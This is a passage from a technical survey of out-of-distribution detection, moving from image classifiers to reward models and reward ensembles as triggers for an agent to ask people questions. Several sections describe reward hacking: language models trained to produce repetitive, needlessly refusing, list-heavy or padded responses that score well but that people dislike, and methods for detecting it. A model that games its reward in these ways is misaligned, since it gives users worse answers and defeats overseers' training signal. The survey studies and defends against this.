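| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 against renditions and sketches, so they usually rated a photograph of a new kind of object as more familiar than a drawing of a known one.

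Energy, ViM and ReAct (a method that truncates extreme activations) all detected renditions, such as sketches and paintings, better than new classes, even when both were similarly far from ImageNet. The team measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on another collection. They divided the renditions and the new classes into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances, and calculated an AUROC for every subset. For energy, the lines fitted to these AUROCs start at about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes. For maximum softmax probability, the difference was not statistically significant. Using another network's features to measure distance might match the images differently.

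A photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. A classifier recognises the bird with nearly 100% confidence, and softmax confidence, energy, ViM and ReAct all rate the picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After a slight zoom, the classifier still predicts "ostrich" with 98% confidence. The zoomed picture is still more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD by softmax confidence, but only 83.7% by energy, 61.6% by ViM and 61.4% by ReAct. At a threshold that catches 75% of the new-class images, ViM and ReAct would also flag the zoomed picture, and an agent using either would ask about a bird it had recognised correctly.

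Some of this sensitivity exists before any training. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on five networks with random weights. Every image is equally new to such a network, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on any set of images. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated severely blurred photographs as unusual and noisy ones as familiar, perhaps because blurring weakens the responses of random filters and noise strengthens them. Detectors on the untrained networks also tended to rate renditions as familiar, whereas detectors on trained networks flag them, so training must change how a network responds to style.

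Sensitivity to style also accounts for much of the apparent progress since maximum softmax probability. With OpenImage-O as the new data, ViM's AUROC was 4.3 percentage points higher than that of maximum softmax probability. ASH-B, which removes many of a network's activations before computing the score, was 5.5 points higher. With ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared, ASH-B was 0.3 points worse, and the largest gain for any detector was 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the methods disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, while ASH-B tends to flag those that look like text.

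Even the small gains on ImageNet-OOD may not help an agent. The maximum logit beat softmax confidence by 0.7 points at detecting new classes, but it was slightly worse at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs, with an AUROC of 0.863 compared with 0.869. Its gain came from rating misclassified photographs as more familiar, which makes the classifier's mistakes harder to detect. Softmax confidence did best in every comparison of failure detection.

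### Why a graded test gives a different answer

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. There is no exact point at which an image becomes different enough to count as OOD, so they graded images by how far they had shifted.

Their method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. They wrote captions that varied either the object or the manner of depiction, such as the style. From these they learned a matrix W that re-expresses any CLIP vector f so that its first half mainly records the object and its second half mainly the appearance:

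f·W = [f_sem, f_cov]

An image's semantic shift is the distance from its f_sem to that of the tenth-nearest ImageNet image, and its covariate shift is the same distance for f_cov. Using the tenth-nearest image is meant to reduce noise. The separation into f_sem and f_cov works fairly well. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs with 67% accuracy from f_sem alone, compared with 70% from the whole vector and 7% from f_cov alone.

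Long and colleagues sorted ImageNet-21K into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift, which gave 64 subsets, and tested eight detectors. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. Covariate shift had much less effect and usually made detection slightly worse. For maximum softmax probability, AUROC rose by 5.6 points per semantic level and fell by 2.0 points per covariate level. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly responded to semantic shift.

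Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that whether new classes are easier to detect than changes in appearance depends on which classes and changes are tested. On a network trained on ImageNet, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.68 for corrupted photographs, 0.87 for renditions, 0.80 for an easier set of new classes and 0.75 for a harder set.

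These results can all be right if detectors respond to both shifts and the tests cover different ranges of each. Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 for each step of semantic shift and by 2 for each step of covariate shift. In a collection that spans eight semantic steps and one covariate step, semantic shift changes the score by up to 8 and covariate shift by up to 2, so a researcher would conclude that the detector responds mainly to new kinds of object. In a test that compares new objects two semantic steps away with drawings two covariate steps away, the new objects add 2 to the score and the drawings add 4, so the same detector seems to respond mainly to style.

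The real collections differ in much the same way. Long and colleagues observe that ImageNet-21K lacks drastic style changes. In ImageNet-OOD, by contrast, the new classes are closely related to known ones, as a coffee maker is to a microwave, and the renditions include origami and embroidery.

Semantic and covariate shift also tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K, so the graded test has few familiar objects in very unfamiliar styles. Only 63 of the million images at the lowest semantic level are in the top three covariate levels. Long and colleagues filled these gaps with generated images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut. Five of the eight detectors got better at flagging these images as the style became more extreme. Mahalanobis distance gained 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level, but semantic shift had the larger effect on most detectors. These results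 are confounded because detectors can partly recognise that an image is generated.

Detectors therefore respond to changes in what an image shows as well as changes in its style, but a large change of style can outweigh a small change of content.

### What harmless changes do to the threshold

In a home, lighting changes every day, while a new kind of object may turn up once a week. If a detector responds to both, most of the robot's questions will be about the lighting. Suppose that of 1,000 scenes in a week, 900 are ordinary, 90 have unusual lighting and 10 contain a new kind of object. The invented counts below show how many scenes of each type would prompt a question at three thresholds.

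| Threshold | Ordinary (of 900) | Unusual lighting (of 90) | New object (of 10) | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 63 | 6 | 114 |
| Medium | 9 | 36 | 3 | 48 |
| High | 1 | 18 | 1 | 20 |

If the household will accept 20 questions a week, the designer has to choose the high threshold. The robot then asks 18 times about lighting and misses nine of the ten new objects. If unusual lighting prompted questions only as often as ordinary scenes do, the medium threshold would produce about 13 questions a week, including three about new objects. The detector's ability to recognise new objects is the same in both cases, but false alarms about lighting prevent the designer from using the medium threshold.

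Real detectors can do even worse. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified images the detector would also reject.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
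| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The classifier correctly classified every image counted here, so asking for an image's class would waste time. Softmax confidence causes the fewest false alarms on changed images, but it still rejects about half of the corrupted photographs and misses a quarter of the new classes.

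A designer can't solve this by setting the threshold on images with varied lighting. If 95% of those images have to pass, the threshold rises, and the detector misses more new objects.

### Detectors that separate the two shifts

One approach is to measure style separately and remove it from the score. Yang, Zhou and Liu do this with a score called SEM:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here p(x) is the estimated density of the network's final features, which reflect both content and style, and p(x_n) is the density of the first-layer statistics, which reflect mostly style. If content and style are independent, p(x) is the product of their densities, and the subtraction leaves only the content. In a dark photograph of a mug, the darkness lowers both p(x) and p(x_n), so the subtraction cancels its effect.

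In a medical test, SEM distinguished familiar chest X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training data, from new CT scans with an AUROC of 0.995. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.11, far below chance. The gain was small on everyday objects, where SEM's average AUROC for similar new classes was 0.757, compared with 0.725 for Mahalanobis distance. At the usual threshold, SEM still missed 87% of the images from those classes.

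Removing style also discards useful evidence. On the original MNIST benchmark, which has no restyled digits, SEM missed 53% of the images from the far-OOD collections, while energy missed 0.4%. The assumption that style and content are independent is also doubtful. Food in a fridge nearly always appears under the fridge's light, so the style of a picture gives some evidence of its content.

Newer detectors reduce the influence of style in other ways. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) checks whether an object's parts fit together consistently, which should depend less on how they look. In a test with restyled known classes and ordinary photographs of new ones, it had an AUROC of 0.796, while competing detectors scored between 0.498 and 0.690. It needs more computation than simpler detectors. Newer detectors do not always do better than older ones. *Ranked Activation Shift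 for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that did about as well as similar methods on full-spectrum ImageNet tests, but a version of ASH, which dates from 2022, did best.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses the fact that a change of weather or light usually affects everything in view. Its test images arrive in small batches that mix known and new classes under the same changing conditions. Detectors that rely on the training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. The proposed method keeps updating the direction in feature space that separates known from new objects in the current conditions. This would suit a robot in a kitchen where a new lamp has changed the light on everything, but days may pass without a new object to compare with the old ones.

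Another option is to give the agent more than one score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that if different inputs can share the same score, there are always two different kinds of shift with exactly the same distribution of scores. No threshold can tell those two shifts apart. The theorem doesn't show that changed lighting and new objects are such a pair. The same reasoning applies to a list of scores if different inputs can share the whole list, but fewer inputs will share a whole list than a single score.

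The DISC method adds noise to an image at several levels and uses a diffusion model to remove it each time. It then compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, local structure, texture and other measures. With M measures and N noise levels, this gives M × N numbers per image. A blurred photograph and a photograph of a new kind of animal might have the same pixel error but differ in texture.

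The team tested whether a small classifier could tell from these numbers which of five OOD collections an image came from. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 34% when it used all the older detectors' scores together. With CIFAR-10 the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%, so combining several scores may have mattered more there than using a diffusion model. The classifier also had labelled examples from each collection, which an agent facing something new would lack. When DISC grouped the ImageNet test images without labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. DISC is also slower than a detector that runs the network once, because it needs several rounds of noise removal per image.

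If such a method worked reliably, an agent could respond differently to different shifts. For example, it might adjust its camera when the light changes and ask questions only when it encounters a new object.

### New to the labels or new to the reward

The line between semantic and covariate shift depends on what the classifier is supposed to distinguish. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat belongs to neither, so it counts as a semantic shift. But the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and for that task a cat belongs to the animal class. They removed as many classes with this ambiguity from ImageNet-OOD as they could.

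Wang and colleagues divide an image's attributes into those that determine its label and those that don't. The same attribute can fall into either group, depending on the labels used. For example, colour matters for the label "ripe tomato" but not for "tomato".

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make a prediction unreliable, and that a detector should also flag the latter. The paper focuses on medical imaging, where training data can rarely include every artefact that might appear. A household robot has the same problem if grease on its lens hides what is on the table.

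Whether novelty matters to the reward doesn't depend on whether it is a changed appearance or a new kind of thing. A garlic press may be a new class to the robot, but if it belongs in the drawer with the other utensils, the robot doesn't need to ask about it. In a dark bedroom, every object keeps its usual label, but someone may be asleep, so it is a bad time to vacuum. A detector that perfectly separated new classes from changed appearance would flag the garlic press and ignore the dark bedroom.

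## How single reward models score unfamiliar responses

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Several detectors for reward models need only one model, so they take less compute than an ensemble. The simplest uses only the rewards.

### Translated and garbled summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, built on the language model DeBERTa. They gave it a text and two summaries and checked whether it gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred. They made unfamiliar inputs by using software to translate the English texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

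They also measured calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it is 80% confident. To compute calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. The last two columns show how well the energy score separated pairs containing a translation from the English pairs.

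| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | | |
| Texts only | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 71.5% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 | 60.2% |

Translating a summary into French doesn't change how good it is, so this is covariate shift, and missing it would do no harm if the rewards stayed reliable. Rewards did stay reliable for translated texts, but accuracy fell by almost 7 percentage points for translated summaries. At the usual threshold, the detector missed the same share of pairs in both cases.

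For finer control, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. Slight garbling reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavier garbling, confidence fell quickly enough to catch up, and the model was better calibrated than on untouched summaries. The translations behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed. A query trigger based on confidence would therefore work best on gibberish, which an agent has little reason to ask about.

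Garbling the texts had much less effect. Even when the text was completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The reward model's scores for many summaries apparently depended little on the text being summarised, and scores that barely depend on the request can't show that the request is new. The researchers don't claim that random words resemble any real shift, and it is unclear whether people's original preferences still apply to badly garbled summaries. They left changes of style and subject to future work.

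### Why a high reward looks familiar

LeVine and colleagues chose energy because it needs only the model's outputs. Developers don't always release a reward model's training data, and outsiders may have no access to its features. In a classifier, a logit rises as an image looks more like the training images of a class, so low energy is a plausible sign of familiarity. A reward instead rises as a response better satisfies the standard people trained the model to apply. The energy of a pair of responses, −log(exp r(A) + exp r(B)), therefore falls whenever either reward rises, whether or not the response is familiar.

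| Pair (invented rewards) | Rewards | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar responses | 1 and 0 | −1.31 |
| A new response with a mistakenly high reward, and a familiar one | 5 and 0 | −5.01 |
| Two familiar but poor responses | −4 and −5 | 3.69 |

If the agent asks people about a response when its energy is above 0, it asks about the two poor responses, which people have already taught it to avoid, and accepts the overrated new one. Adding 4 to both rewards in the first row would also lower the energy, to −5.31, without changing the predicted preference.

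Energy still did better than chance on the translations, probably because translated summaries tended to get lower rewards. An agent that seeks high rewards would undo this advantage. Suppose the rewards of unfamiliar responses follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. If a response with the mean reward is paired with a familiar response that scores 0, the pair's energy is −0.31, which is higher than that of the familiar pair in the table. But if the agent generates 100 unfamiliar responses and keeps the best, its reward will be about 4 and the pair's energy about −4.02. Since the detector treats lower energy as more familiar, unfamiliar responses look more familiar to it as the agent searches harder for reward.

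### Distance in a compressed space

A high reward doesn't count as a sign of familiarity under Mahalanobis distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to detect reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well but that people wouldn't like. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, first compresses its features.

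For each response, an encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The model draws the numbers from those distributions, and a small network turns them into a reward. Training minimises

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β × (compression penalty)

The penalty sums ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) over all the numbers for both responses. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response, which makes the numbers pure noise. With β at 0.1 and σ at 1, moving one μ from 0 to 1 adds 0.05 to the loss, so training favours the move only if it lowers the preference prediction loss by more than 0.05.

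The detector computes the mean and covariance of the compressed vectors for responses that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. It then measures how far each later response lies from that mean. If the vectors are normally distributed, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, and the detector flags any distance so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. For vectors of 128 numbers, the average squared distance is 128 and the limit is about 168.

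Compression helps by removing irrelevant features, whose noise can hide a shift, as it does in image classifiers. After compression, an otherwise average response has to move about 6.3 standard deviations in one direction to reach the limit of 168. With 4,096 independent features, it would have to move about 14.6 standard deviations to reach the corresponding limit.

Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 datasets. They asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In plots of the distances, the hacked responses lay far from the others. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better results than continuing to train against a standard reward model. Plain Euclidean distance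 didn't separate the hacked responses from the others. In a standard reward model's features, being an outlier didn't reliably mean that a response was hacked.

The compression that makes this detector work could also make it miss novelty that matters to the reward. Suppose that no comparison in training depended on a patient's age. Any number in the compressed vector that encodes age would then incur the penalty without helping to predict preferences, so training would push it towards noise. If a chatbot later recommends an adult dose of a painkiller for a toddler, the compressed vector, the reward and the distance may all be the same as for an adult. InfoRM discards such differences by design, whereas image classifiers lose the difference between cats and dogs as a side effect of training.

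Miao and colleagues have evidence that the information InfoRM discards is mostly harmful. They compared InfoRM with a standard reward model on four outside benchmarks for each of the four language models. InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.9%. The two reward models were about equally accurate on test questions from the training datasets. InfoRM also led to shorter responses, which suggests that the standard model had been rewarding length for its own sake.

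This is good evidence that compression helps when new responses differ in qualities people have already judged. It doesn't cover the case of the toddler, whose age didn't matter in any earlier comparison. The hacked responses don't test such a case either, because people must have had many chances to reject repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant answers in the training data. Reward hacking disappeared at every setting of β from 0.1 upwards, but Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 because compressing too much could lose information that preferences depend on.

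The distances also measure how far the language model has moved from its own earlier responses, whereas an agent deciding when to ask needs to measure how far a response is from those that people compared. If the model already recommended adult doses for toddlers before reinforcement learning, those responses help define what counts as normal.

### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, borrow a technique that researchers use to make agents explore. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the output of a fixed network on familiar inputs. Its error should be larger on unfamiliar ones. An exploring agent gets a bonus for a large error, while Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the reward:

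cautious reward = r(x, y) − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the features come from a hidden layer of the reward model. The predictor needs no human labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on a language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the samples include more answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. The table shows the share of correct answers when N was 512.

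| Test | Reward alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty still helped on the last two kinds of problem, even though the predictor had never trained on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model chose so badly that ignoring its rewards altogether worked best.

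Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the fixed network used the reward model's own features, and 74.9% at the same penalty weight when it had random weights, as in the original technique. Larger predictors roughly halved the training error, but final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become good enough to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

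Two examples suggest that much of what the penalty detects is format. One long, wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. It spelled out many steps but didn't present the result in the required form. For another problem, a short, correct answer in the right form rose from 976th to first. A wrong answer in the usual format might get only a small penalty. A response about something new might too, if the reward model's features barely change.

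Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear model, where the learned reward is right in familiar directions of feature space and can be wrong in all the others. The proof assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the unfamiliar directions, so avoiding them loses nothing. This assumption may suit maths problems, where odd formatting doesn't affect the answer, but it fails in cases like lava, which does affect the true reward.

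Best-of-N sampling uses the error only to compare candidates, so it can't detect that a whole situation is new. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1 and errors of 3 and 0.5, with λ at 1. Their cautious rewards are −1 and 0.5, so the system returns the second answer. If an unfamiliar topic adds 2 to both errors, the cautious rewards fall to −3 and −1.5, and the system still returns the second answer. An agent could ask a person when the error exceeds a threshold, but this experiment measured only the accuracy of the chosen answers.

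### Intervals around a reward

Another approach is to predict a range of rewards. The method UARM, from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. It builds its intervals by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to determine how wide an interval has to be:

1. The network predicts a series of quantiles for the rating a response might get. With ten bands between neighbouring quantiles, each band should contain the true rating a tenth of the time. The median serves as the reward.
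2. For every held-out response, the method counts how many adjacent bands it needs to cover the actual rating, always choosing the narrowest run of bands of a given length.
3. It finds the count that is enough for 90% of the held-out responses.
4. The interval for a new response is its narrowest run of that many bands.

If the count is eight, a response with bands 0.2 wide gets an interval of 1.6, and one with bands 1 wide gets an interval of 8.

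During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and training encourages those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A wordy response full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the average to 9, so training discourages a helpful response that scores 8. UARM multiplies each response's influence by

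S / (S + Nᵢ)

where S estimates the real variation in reward within the group and Nᵢ is a noise variance calculated from the width of the response's interval. If S is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, while one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

To test the intervals, the team measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained among the half of the test responses with the least uncertainty.

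| Dataset | Random half | Half chosen by a deep ensemble | Half chosen by UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 63% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 88% | 99% |

UARM did best on all three, but each test set came from the same collection as the training data. The results show that it can rank familiar responses by how predictable their ratings are, but they don't test whether it can recognise unfamiliar ones.

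The guarantee has the same limit because it assumes that the held-out and new responses are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, at least 90% of the intervals contain the true rating on average, but coverage can be much lower for unusual responses. If 5% of responses are unusual and all their intervals miss the true rating, covering 95% of the others still gives overall coverage of 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. A second theorem guarantees coverage for almost every individual response as the calibration data grow without limit, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones. That assumption is doubtful for a response unlike the training data.

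An interval is narrow when people rated responses with similar features consistently. If the advice about the toddler has the same features as sound advice for adults, it gets the same narrow interval. A trigger based on width can also fire unnecessarily, because disagreement between people widens the interval. It would keep prompting questions about whether to fold or roll the towels.

Pan and colleagues warn that the intervals may become unreliable if the distribution shifts severely while the language model is training, because the calibration data come from the original distribution. They propose recalibrating during training, but leave this and broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. Recalibrating would require ratings of the new responses, so something other than the intervals would have to prompt the agent to ask for them.

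### New topics and new values

A detector matters less if reward models already judge new topics and values correctly, and some do surprisingly well. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on short stories with two possible endings, one that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. They chose a test set that favours norms unlike the others in the collection, and they didn't tell the models the norm. Five leading models preferred the norm-following ending in 88% to 95% of cases. However, these norms are unusual only within that collection, and the models had probably encountered most of them in pretraining.

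The same models could fail on equally ordinary judgements when the prompt changed. In one test, they had to score a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one. The model that ranked highest of the five on a standard benchmark was right 39% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question, and 99.6% of the time when the prompt included instructions for the task. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore attribute the low scores to the format of the test rather than a lack of ethical judgement, though an agent would still have acted on the wrong rewards.

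Other new tests mostly vary style. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for one of four responses, which differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Across 24 reward models, the best accuracy was 70% for choosing between two responses (chance is 50%) and 49% for choosing among all four (chance is 25%). Style is relevant to the reward here because the user has asked for a particular style. The test doesn't show how reward models score responses about new subjects.

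The evidence on new subjects and cultures is more limited and less encouraging. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) tested ten reward models on prompts selected from an open-ended pool. The models ranked very differently than on conventional benchmarks, and the tests revealed systematic failures to generalise. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model to judge behaviour in its cultural setting, cites growing evidence that good general performance doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages, subjects or cultures. In robotics, *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush, which may assign arbitrary values to states containing modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same role in the task.

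When the comparisons don't determine a reward model's values, those values may come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) had ten leading reward models, based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to prompts such as one about the "greatest thing". The Gemma-based models ranked words for moral concepts differently from the Llama-based ones. A reward model can therefore have a definite preference that came from pretraining rather than from comparisons, and a single score doesn't show which of the two it came from.

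## Why reward ensembles agree about states none has seen

A single reward model gives a definite score even where people's comparisons don't determine one. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is meant to reveal these cases, but members trained in similar ways tend to give them similar scores.

### Disagreement as a query trigger

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of people's comparisons of clips. To choose new pairs of clips for people to compare, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it would use. Each predictor estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in each pair, and the system selected the pairs on which those estimates varied most.

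The team called this a crude approximation to the value of an answer, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Gleave and Irving (2022) write in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

The timing of requests for comparisons also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Requesting comparisons throughout training adds ones that cover states the agent has newly reached. Randomly chosen comparisons also have this benefit, so the benefit is not evidence that ensemble disagreement selects the right comparisons.

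Disagreement works as a trigger only if the ensemble members extrapolate differently wherever data are missing. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it only fits each member to the comparisons. Any differences elsewhere come from the members' starting weights and their samples of the data.

### One ensemble, two measures of disagreement

Suppose three reward models extrapolate linearly, as ReLU networks do far enough from their data. Their rewards for a new state rise by 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 per unit of distance, and all three assign a reward of 0 to a familiar alternative. Spread means the standard deviation across the three models.

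| Distance | Rewards | Spread of rewards | Probability that people prefer the new state | Spread of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.711, 0.731, 0.750 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.989, 0.993, 0.996 | 0.0035 |

An agent that asks when the spread of rewards exceeds 0.3 will ask at distance 10 but not at distance 2. If it asks when the spread of probabilities exceeds 0.01, it will do the opposite. The sigmoid flattens near 1, so the members' growing disagreement about the reward almost disappears from their predicted preferences.

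The spread across the ensemble in the reward gap between two options is a better measure far from the data, because the gap doesn't flatten out and arbitrary constants also cancel.

An agent that used these three models to calculate the value of an answer wouldn't ask at either distance, because all three rank the new state above the familiar one, so L(s) is zero. Not asking is the right decision only if the true reward function resembles one of the three.

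### Errors that every member makes

Disagreement can reveal only part of an ensemble's error. If r* is the true reward and r̄ is the members' average, then

average of (rₖ − r*)² = (r̄ − r*)² + average of (rₖ − r̄)²

The last term is the disagreement. The term before it is the error of the members' average, which comparing the members cannot detect. If the true reward at distance 2 is −3, the members' average squared error is 16.007, of which 16 comes from the error of their average and 0.007 from disagreement.

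*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) derives a similar split for models that predict the next token, dividing their error into a visible part, which disagreement captures, and an invisible part, which it does not. In the paper's measurements, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a larger share of the error in larger models. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle.

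They also found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical notation, so ensembles do react to some unfamiliar inputs. But these results are averages over large amounts of text, and an ensemble that does well on average can still be unanimously wrong about one urn.

### Members with the same pretrained model

Gleave and Irving tested the trigger on language models. Each member of their ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters, with a newly randomised final layer. They fine-tuned all of its weights on people's comparisons of summaries. To make the members differ, they trained each one on a random selection of about half the comparisons, counting each comparison twice.

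The system could learn from 4,096 comparisons out of a pool of more than 90,000. At each step it drew 16 at random and received the human answer for the one that looked most informative. Gleave and Irving tried choosing the comparison with the least confident prediction and the one whose predictions varied most across ensemble members. They also tried Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and follows its predictions. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

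Either the uncertainty estimates were poor, the rules used them badly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative. To find out which, the researchers replaced the human answers with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The variance therefore explained at most 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in how the errors ranked.

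The ensemble's probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. Calibration is an average over many predictions, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

More members of the same kind would probably have added little, although Gleave and Irving suggest that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the noise that comes from having few members. If the members' rewards follow a normal distribution, the relative error in a variance estimated from K of them is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 22% for 42. Going from three to 42 therefore removed most of this noise, yet the correlation stayed low.

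Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model only slightly, so it needs few comparisons but also leaves the members little room to differ. The experiment covered only summaries, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat, and included no separately pretrained models for comparison.

### Members with separate pretraining

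In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made that comparison. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but differed much more when picking the best of 16 new responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, while models from the same run tended to overestimate the same responses. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation.

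Separate pretraining also made ensembles more useful. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained members beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five members from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the tested models' errors. Evaluation with a second judge, which wasn't trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking.

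Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately had blind spots. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a chatbot, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, as it did when they used three of the five members individually. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Summaries from models trained with an ensemble doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

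The researchers explain that training can push a language model into regions where all reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". The reward models in their ensemble were pretrained separately but still shared an architecture, a source of text and a set of human comparisons, all of which stay the same when only the random seed changes.

Separate pretraining is expensive, so most ensembles share part of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this loses by training small language models together for a while and then letting them continue separately. Compared with fully independent models, the share of disagreement lost was about

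0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

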